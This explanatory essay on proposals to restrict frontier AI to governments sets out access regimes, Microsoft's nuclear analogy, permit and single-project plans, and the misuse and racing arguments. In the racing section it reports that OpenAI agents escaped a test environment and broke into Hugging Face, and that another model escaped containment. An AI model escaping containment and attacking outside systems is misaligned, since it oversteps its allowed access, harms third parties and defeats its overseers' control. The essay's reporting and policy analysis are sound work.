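# Restricting the most powerful AI systems to governments: the arguments and the practical costs

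## What does it mean to restrict AI to governments?

Restricting AI to governments means reserving the most capable AI systems for state bodies, or for organisations that a state has licensed, and keeping them from companies, researchers and the public. The United States has no law requiring this. But in 2026, AI developers held back their strongest models from general sale because the models could damage computer security, and in June the US government ordered one developer, Anthropic, to block all foreign nationals from using two of them.

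Restricting AI to governments can mean several different policies. A state could let only its intelligence agencies use a model that a private company trained and still owns. It could ban private companies from training such a model. It could also buy the company and keep selling the model to everyone, which many people would call government control even though nobody loses access.

### Weights, hosting and chips

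A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. In 2026, frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the list changes every few months.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Willison (2026) reports in *27th July 2026* that the download is 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, but the computing power is harder to get. The chip-rental firm Vast.ai says in *Kimi K3* that the model needs one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. For Meta's older and smaller Llama 3.1 405B, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that the chips alone cost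 a minimum of about $200,000. Few users need to buy a server, though, because other companies will run a published model for them, and Willison found seven already selling the use of Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and Moonshot cannot later take it back. Anthropic and OpenAI offer hosted access to their frontier models, which means they keep the weights and users send requests over the internet. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gave an early explanation of why a developer would do this. A developer who hosts a system can control how people use it and stop them from modifying it. The host can watch for abuse, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. They cite an experiment in which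 researchers undid the safety training of an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

Whoever controls compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, also has some control over who can develop and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that compute appeals to states as a means of control because chips are physical objects that officials can identify and count, and their supply chain has a few bottlenecks, whereas trained models and algorithms are easy to share. Cloud companies that rent out chips can refuse developers or users, so the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests they could become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI.

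A state that wants to restrict a model can put pressure on the developer, the cloud company or the chip seller. Once the model's weights are public, pressuring the developer can no longer restrict it, and pressuring the cloud company or chip seller does little to stop someone who already owns a server.

### Using, training and owning

Access is about who may use a model, development about who may train one, and ownership about who holds shares in the company. The word "nationalisation" blurs these distinctions. The Cairo Review's essay makes the same criticism and focuses instead on who has custody of a system, who may release it and who controls access to it.

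Government ownership is the easiest idea to separate from restricting access. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would run the companies' research like a national laboratory and their computing like an electricity or water utility, with nationwide distribution, so public ownership would not shut anyone out. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50 percent government stake in large AI companies, a proposal that R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* reports and opposes. A stake of that size would not by itself take a model away from any user. A government can also control what a company does with a model without owning any of the company. *Soft Nationalization* treats this as a plausible American outcome, with strong control over national-security uses, much less over commercial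 ones, and little or no ownership.

Restricting who may use a model is also different from restricting who may develop it. If only state agencies may use a certain model but a private company trains it, the company's engineers still have access to the weights, and somebody must decide whether they count as users. If only the state may train such models, it could still let everyone use them.

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) classifies access by which parts of a model the developer shares (such as its weights or only its answers), what users can do with the model (ask questions, inspect it or retrain it) and which groups get access. A government tester who may retrain a model and a customer who may only chat with it both have access, so a rule that treats them alike will be either very loose or very strict.

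### A ladder of regimes

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release between fully open and fully closed. These levels describe a developer's options, and even at the closed end the developer still has the model. A state can go further and deny the developer access too. From loosest to strictest, the regimes are open weights, general release, trusted access, licensed bodies, state-only access, state-only development, and a ban that also applies to governments.

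Releasing a model's weights openly is the loosest level of access and the only one that nobody can reverse. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, but a licence restrains only people who expect to be taken to court for breaking it.

Under general release, anyone with an account can use a hosted model, but the developer blocks particular uses. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, Anthropic routes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8. The blocks also affect ordinary work. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, when Moonshot ran Fable 5 on its own coding benchmark, which includes security tasks, 13 of the 80 tasks triggered this rerouting and Fable 5 refused one more.

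Trusted access means release only to users whom the developer or a government has vetted. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes a programme for verified security professionals, which has had three tiers of access since October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding exploitable flaws, which OpenAI offered first to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. A single model can also have two levels of access at once. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but keep its full cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers.

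With licensed bodies, the state chooses the users instead of the company. There has been one near case. While its June restriction on Anthropic was still in force, the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That was an exception to an emergency measure, whereas a licensing system would need standing criteria and a way for organisations to apply.

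State-only access means that only government bodies, and contractors acting for them, may use a given model or capability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a similar but milder and temporary arrangement. It invites developers to give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets them.

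State-only development reserves training above a given level for government projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the forms such a project could take: nationalised companies, a separate government effort, or a partnership between the two. It could also begin without a ban on private development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led allied project that gets the most advanced chips first, or eventually gets all of them, so that private developers join it and "perhaps four projects" become perhaps one. *Microsoft’s president compares AI’s most dangerous capabilities to nuclear power* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, floated a version of state-only development in December 2026, with nuclear research as his model. This is the first option here that restricts who can make models rather than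 who can use them, and a state-only developer would still need a rule on access.

The strictest regime is a ban that applies to everyone. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The wording of such a ban matters because a law against private superintelligence could leave an army free to build it. Toh and Jain's scheme avoids this gap by including a limit beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system "under any access regime".

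### Five choices

Any regime that restricts access to AI has to specify which capability it covers, who gets access, at what stage it applies, how long it lasts, and who decides. Executive Order 14409 addresses all five, though developers take part voluntarily and the order expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement.

The capability is cyber skill, which agencies measure with a classified test. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The EU's AI Act uses a cruder measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Toh and Jain prefer direct tests of dangerous abilities, since better algorithms keep changing how much ability a given amount of compute produces. But officials can't test a model before it exists, so a rule about who may *train* one has to depend on something they can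 know in advance, which at present is mostly the amount of compute.

The order gives access first to the federal government and then to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer select together. Access could also be restricted by other criteria, some of which are hard to apply. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the June restriction on Anthropic was based on nationality and covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by suspending the two models for all customers.

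The stage covered is the period before release to those partners. This leaves out earlier internal use, although a developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before planning any release. A stricter regime could start at internal use or at training.

Thirty days is a short, fixed period. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, had a less definite end. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the project's purpose as allowing time for repairs before similar models became generally available or reached attackers, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen. A permanent restriction rests on a much stronger claim, that the capability will never be safe in other hands.

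The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models the order covers, in consultation with other officials. Toh and Jain would rather have an independent evaluation body certify models against published criteria. RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly objects that outsiders cannot see the order's threshold. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and test models come from a published statute.

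### Who counts as the government?

An "only governments" rule is hard to turn into a list of users. The same executive order tells officials to help agencies get covered frontier models "where appropriate", and to give the same help to state and local authorities and to operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Many of those operators are private, and if they count as partners, a restriction to "government and its partners" could admit thousands of organisations.

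A narrow reading also has problems. Contractors do much of the state's technical work, and their staff may also serve commercial clients. Private companies and universities manage most of the US national laboratories for the government. If the rule names only executive agencies, it leaves out the legislature that approves the funding and the courts that hear disputes. Even a single agency can have divided interests. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so when it finds a software flaw, it has reasons both to get the flaw fixed and to keep it available for its own use.

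A rule restricting AI to governments would have to specify which governments. The June restriction made no exception for allies, yet Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, works with Microsoft, an American company, on testing high-risk capabilities, as the institute announced in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

### One model at each level

One example is a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Something close to this already exists. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Defenders use such a model to learn what to repair, and attackers use it to break in. The table shows how each step up the ladder affects one ordinary user, a community bank.

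| Regime | Who could use the model's full cyber skill | Where the bank stands |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with a suitable server or an account with a host, criminals and foreign states included | Can run it or rent it, as can anyone attacking the bank |
| General release | Nobody outside the developer, unless they defeat the safeguards | Can use the model for everyday programming, but not to write attacks on its own systems |
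| Trusted access | Security firms, researchers and agencies that have passed vetting | Can apply, or hire a firm that has passed |
| Licensed bodies | Holders of a state licence, such as grid operators, and probably agencies | Depends on whether the criteria reach small banks |
| State-only access | Agencies and their contractors, perhaps including the developer's staff | Waits for an agency to pass on a warning or a repair |
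| State-only development | The government project and whoever it admits | Depends on a separate access rule |
| Ban that binds governments too | Nobody lawfully | No model, and no agency with one to help it |

How the bank fares under state-only access depends on whether the state shares what it finds, which the access rule doesn't settle. Executive Order 14409 also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. Through a body like that, the bank could get the fix for a flaw in Windows without using the model itself. It is much less likely to get a fix for software its own staff wrote, because someone with access to the model would first have to examine that software.

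## Who proposes putting the strongest AI in state hands, and on what terms?

People who want the state to take charge of the strongest AI have written mostly about who should build it and much less about who should be able to use it. The proposals come from a large technology company, members of Congress, a congressional advisory commission and several independent researchers. They range from letting a government delay a model's release to creating a single laboratory for the whole world, and few would reserve a finished model for government users.

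### Microsoft's nuclear comparison

Microsoft made its proposal on 8 December 2026 in an essay by its president, Brad Smith, and a longer policy paper, both titled *AI safety can't wait*. Smith (2026) argues that AI must stay under human control and that it is moving faster than society's ability to keep the public safe. He wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027.

Smith models his proposal on the nuclear industry. He says private companies can generate nuclear electricity but can't possess the fuel that powers nuclear submarines, and governments and national laboratories keep the most advanced research to themselves. Companies get to use a technology as scientists refine it and come to understand its dangers. Sataua quotes his conclusion, "A similar approach should be considered for AI." Under this model, the authorities would lift a restriction piece by piece, whenever they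 judged that something was safe enough to sell. Nuclear practice offers no obvious test for judging whether an AI capability is safe enough.

Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that Smith would bar private companies from two uses of AI. The first is applications designed to break encryption, the codes that protect bank accounts and power grids. The second is autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited compute, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without meaningful human oversight.

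Under the encryption rule, the NSA could have an AI code-breaker but Microsoft could not. This would be state-only access in the strict sense, though for a single capability. But a rule about what a tool is "designed" for may be hard to apply, because a company that trains a model to be good at mathematics and programming may end up with a code-breaker unintentionally. Three days before Smith's essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

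The self-improvement rule would not cover research in which AI does much of the work under human oversight. It also applies only to private companies, so its wording would let a government laboratory run the process that Smith considers too dangerous for Microsoft.

Smith's remarks on compute come closest to state-only development. His essay suggests that lawmakers consider limiting how much compute private companies may use at the absolute frontier. He went further on CNBC, saying of 2029 or 2030 that "maybe that compute should be in a national lab", and named Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic as companies that would then not have it.

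Microsoft was more tentative than the headlines about taking dangerous AI out of private hands. Its policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), has a section on placing legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but in the summary the company calls only for an evidence-based "conversation about whether" to put them off limits. Smith also uses the word "considered" in both his sentence about national laboratories and his suggestion about compute.

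Microsoft is much less tentative about government testing, which it wants the law to require before the release of models at the "true frontier". Executive Order 14409, by comparison, only invites developers to take part. Microsoft argues that such models may have new abilities that nobody yet understands well, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that help in judging them. If the tests went badly, the government could halt the release until the developer had made the model safer. The developer would still have the model during the halt, and its staff could presumably go on using it. Microsoft's proposed limits on autonomous AI research would restrict more of a developer's internal work, since that research happens before any release. Those limits would tighten in stages as the systems became more capable and more independent.

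Microsoft also wants Congress to give officials powers now that they might need later, in case another capability becomes "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making or control". Officials would begin by demanding information and tests. They could then require safeguards, monitoring and conditions on deployment, and finally restrict a developer's computing power or bring in "stronger public control". The paper therefore describes a legal route to something like state-only development, but it doesn't call for anyone to take that route yet.

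Most customers would encounter the plan through identity checks. Cloud companies and developers would have to find out who was obtaining very large amounts of compute or special access to risky capabilities, and who ultimately controlled that customer. They would also watch for misuse afterwards, somewhat as banks do. This would make trusted access a legal duty. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest clouds, so it would do much of the checking. Sataua reports that Microsoft has offered to help smaller providers set up the same safeguards.

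Constantin reports that Microsoft wants government testing to exclude open-weight models, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. This leaves a large gap in the plan, because nobody can recall those models after release. A developer could publish the weights of a model at the true frontier without waiting for the government tests that a similar hosted model would have to undergo.

Microsoft has wanted some form of government permission for powerful AI models for years. In 2023 Smith presented a blueprint that included licensing them, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* Moving the most advanced research into national laboratories would go well beyond licensing, because a licensed company can keep doing the research itself.

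### Permits to train

Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would in practice set up a permit system, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Laboratories would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would decide what counts as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed. Laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

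Despite the bill's name, private companies could keep building advanced models with the department's consent. The permits apply to developers, and those with permits would still decide whether to sell their models to customers. But the state's own access would grow, because complete access to a laboratory's digital systems would presumably include the servers that hold its model weights.

The restriction's strictness would depend heavily on the secretary who set the threshold. One secretary could set it so high that only a handful of laboratories needed permits, and a successor could lower it until it covered models used in ordinary business. The secretary would also decide when the restriction ended for a given kind of model, since raising the threshold would free everything below it.

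In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a permit system in which regulators would approve individual training runs, as they already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A developer would first notify the government of a planned run. Later it might also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, the security of the site and the plans for testing. If the regulator was not convinced, the run would not go ahead. The regulator would decide again before release, and could then demand more tests or better safeguards.

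Belfield would make developers comply by controlling access to chips. The latest chips are scarce, and a government could allow only companies that accept oversight to collect enough of them for a frontier training run. He would apply a similar condition to other countries through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. Like the bill in Congress, his plan would restrict who may train a model. Once a model had passed the regulator's review, its developer could offer it to the public.

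### One project instead of several companies

Permits leave several developers in business, which some writers think is too many. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, proposed an influential alternative in an April 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He imagined an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where researchers would try to build AI far beyond human ability. The law would forbid anyone else from trying. Companies could sell the results only once the researchers had proved them safe. Later in 2023, Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute.

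Of these proposals, Hogarth's has the clearest rule for ending the restriction. A system could leave the island only once researchers had proved it safe, which may never be possible. Ordinary AI products would stay on sale in the meantime, because the ban covers only attempts to build extremely powerful AI.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a similar monopoly for an international body. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Developers could still build narrow models for particular tasks. The members would share the benefits fairly among themselves, which could mean access to the models, or only the medicines and money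 that the models helped to produce. The paper deliberately leaves aside whether states would agree to the moratorium.

Hogarth and the consortium's designers wanted to slow the race between developers, but in Washington the idea of a single project has appealed more to people who want to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the AI companies to work with it roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, and the core research team to move to a secure site. He was mainly forecasting what officials would do once they took the technology seriously, but he also thought they would be right to do it.

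Later the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). It wanted Congress to fund the programme and to let the executive branch sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It did not ask Congress to stop those companies from training or selling their own models, although the name suggests a state monopoly, because the original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret under the US Army.

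A government that wanted a monopoly might get one without imposing a ban or buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how this could happen under the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch compel companies to accept national defence contracts and lets the President control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the government used those powers to claim the computing resources needed for frontier training, no private developer could train a frontier model. She adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

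Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is likely or desirable. She therefore describes its internal rules more fully than its advocates do. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. The project would have to show that it was safe to continue before each new stage, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. The teams working on the models would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff would have a protected way to object to decisions, with a representative to keep them anonymous.

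She also wants the project's leaders to remain willing to abandon the race if the evidence shows that they can't control what they are building. That would end the project's own work, but it wouldn't necessarily let anyone else start. She says leaders should plan from the beginning for what happens after success. Her discussion of that stage leaves out domestic customers and focuses on hostile states, covering how to avoid sabotage and how to use a decisive advantage without violence or provoking retaliation.

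Belfield proposes building a single project slowly, with allies. The United States and its partners would agree on a pilot, run it, and invest more if it went well. They would then merge the remaining private projects into the project, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Access to advanced chips is again the incentive to join. He argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single country, and he wants its benefits shared widely. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

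His plan also assumes, as he says openly, that better models will keep requiring much more compute. Frontier training would then soon cost more than almost any company could pay, and a shared project would look natural. He accepts that there would be much less reason for the project if researchers found a much cheaper way to train such models, or a way to spread the training over many small sites. Either discovery would also weaken any other plan that relies on chips to maintain a monopoly.

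### Public ownership with open use

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also want national laboratories, but to keep AI available to the public if the companies go bankrupt, rather than to keep dangerous work away from companies until it is safe, as Smith proposes. Their plan takes effect only if investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic can't make enough money. Congress would then turn the two companies into government agencies, with local or regional bodies owning the computing. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories, and that several countries let the public run models on national supercomputers.

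A government could also buy shares and leave the companies in business. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, a hostile account, notes that President Trump has shown sympathy for Bernie Sanders's idea of a 50 percent public stake. Trump spoke of the American public becoming a partner in the companies and sharing the wealth. *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had offered the federal government a stake by early July 2026. In October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump, asked about taking stakes in the two companies, answered "I might. Maybe I could do that."

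The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a government which shares in the profits will end up directing the companies. That could happen, and a government with half the votes could try to make a company withdraw a model. But that would be a separate decision from taking the shares, and it would be expensive for the government as an owner, because a state that holds shares to pay its citizens a dividend has a reason to want more customers.

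### The proposals on the ladder

Of these proposals, only Smith's rule on encryption would require strict state-only access. The island and the consortium restrict who may build models, but could have much the same effect for as long as they kept their models internal. The table places each proposal at the nearest level on the ladder of regimes.

| Proposal | Who could build the models it covers | Who could use them | Nearest level |
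|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: encryption-breaking AI | Governments | Governments | State-only access, for one capability |
| Smith: advanced research in national laboratories | Governments and national laboratories | Companies too, once the technology is safe enough | State-only development, as an idea to consider |
| Microsoft: testing and power to halt | Private companies | The public, after government tests | General release, with a delay |
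| Ban Superintelligence Act | Laboratories with a federal permit | Whoever those laboratories sell to | Licensed bodies, for training |
| Hogarth's island | One secure facility | Nobody outside until researchers prove the AI safe | Close to state-only development |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | The consortium | Unclear; member states share the benefits | State-only development, across countries |
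| Aschenbrenner's forecast | A government project with companies as contractors | Whoever the project admits | State-only development, as a prediction |
| US-China Commission | A government programme, and companies as before | No new limit | None; it adds a public programme |
| Hastings-Woodhouse: centralised project | One US government project | Whoever the project admits | State-only development, as a scenario |
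| Belfield: allied partnership | Allied governments and companies together | Unclear; benefits shared widely | Close to state-only development, through incentives |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders | Public agencies and any surviving companies | Everyone | General release |
| Bernie Sanders's 50 percent stake | The same companies as now | The same customers as now | General release |

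## What is the case for state-only access, and how strong is it?

Smith's rule on encryption would let the state use a capability that private companies could not. Supporters of such rules can appeal to four arguments, which concern misuse, racing between companies, the security of dangerous models, and democratic legitimacy. Each gives the state a reason to act on frontier AI. But to justify state-only access, an argument must also explain why an agency should have the model when a vetted bank or security firm should not.

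### Misuse

The misuse argument has two main premises: some AI capabilities would let a few people do enormous harm, and a developer who offers such a capability widely can't keep it from those people. Its conclusion is that the state should keep the capability to itself if the harm outweighs what everyone else gains from access.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from tests of hacking ability. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an early Mythos model, on exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of data. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network and estimated that a human would need 20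 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one network and in 3 of 10 on a second, where every earlier model had failed. The institute also tracks the length of tasks, measured in hours of work for a human expert, that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

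These two networks were easy targets because they had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with a foothold inside. The institute's next network, Zero Energy, was more realistic. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Again no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

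The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the result shows what the model could do for someone with unrestricted access, not what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. The second premise of the misuse argument depends on how well safeguards and vetting work, and the test didn't measure either.

Evidence on biological weapons is more mixed, and much of it concerns older models. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, tested models and virologists on practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. But advice may not be enough to make a beginner competent in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised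 trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The models in that trial were more than a year old by December 2026, so it is weak evidence of what current ones add. A biological attacker also needs materials, and governments can intervene there too. The policy paper published with Smith's essay recommends stronger screening of customers and of the genetic sequences they order.

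The main objection to the misuse argument is that defenders need dangerous capabilities too. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in an August 2026 letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. In the same letter, the companies said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, suffered a break-in in July 2026. It used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to resolve the incident because of limits on the frontier models, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face*. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts software security.

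A supporter of restriction can reply that releasing the capability to everyone on the same day would help attackers first. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. I find this a convincing argument for giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't support state-only access, because most defenders work for private organisations.

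### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The encryption in wide use today relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Organisations have begun moving to "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different problems and should also withstand quantum computers. In 2026 AI models started finding weaknesses in both kinds of cryptography.

Anthropic published its early findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the company announced on 30 November that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the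 quantum era, and independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

Anthropic and OpenAI were far more secretive about the weaknesses in internet cryptography that each had found with unreleased models. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal bodies said the same day that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in current use, but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

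These messages left even security experts unsure how worried to be. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement to ease the alarm, confirming the discoveries. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies brought forward the upgrade of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

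The episode supports the first premise of the misuse argument. A general-purpose model can find weaknesses in mathematics that many people rely on, and publishing the method could harm people who have never used AI. But private companies made the discovery and decided to report it. A rule barring everyone outside government from using such models would have had to exempt the companies' own researchers, or the companies might not have learned what their models could do.

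But this does not show that companies can be left to decide. The secret stayed safe because two companies both chose not to publish, and either could have revealed it alone. They also point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the companies had committed, in an agreement with the White House, to act responsibly. But a legal duty to report such findings would be firmer than a promise, and would cover companies that had promised nothing.

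A government laboratory might not have handled the discovery any better. The NSA has the same mixed motives about a weak code as about a software flaw, and cryptographers generally gain confidence in a standard when many outsiders have tried to break it. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing its new standards now. If government agencies alone had such models, the public would have to trust those agencies to disclose which codes they had broken.

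### Racing

The racing argument is that companies can't slow down alone. Each may believe that slower development would be safer but expects its rivals to carry on. Sataua reports that Smith thinks even the most safety-minded laboratories believe that "slowing down will only cede ground to competitors". Since no company can stop the others, the argument goes, the state has to take over.

OpenAI did slow down in 2026, after a serious accident. In July its agents escaped a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, an incident that Hugging Face resolved with a Chinese model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned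 reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring far more of its training and testing, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the pause. Days earlier it had published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI stopped training again in September when another internal model escaped from a restricted environment, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. That pause ended on 1 October.

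So a company can slow down alone, even at real cost to itself. But these pauses lasted only days or weeks, and they followed accidents that had already embarrassed OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both approaching potentially record-breaking stock listings, when a long delay would be especially expensive. I think the racing argument is right that a slowdown of a year or more would need a rule that binds competitors.

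Under state-only access, companies could still train new models and race just as hard to become the government's supplier. Losing public customers might slow them by cutting their income, but that would be an indirect and unreliable way to set a safe pace. State-only development would end the race between American companies, but it could speed up the race between countries, which was the purpose of the programme the US-China Commission proposed. If companies are moving too fast, a law can set the same limits on training for all of them without changing the rules on access.

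### Security

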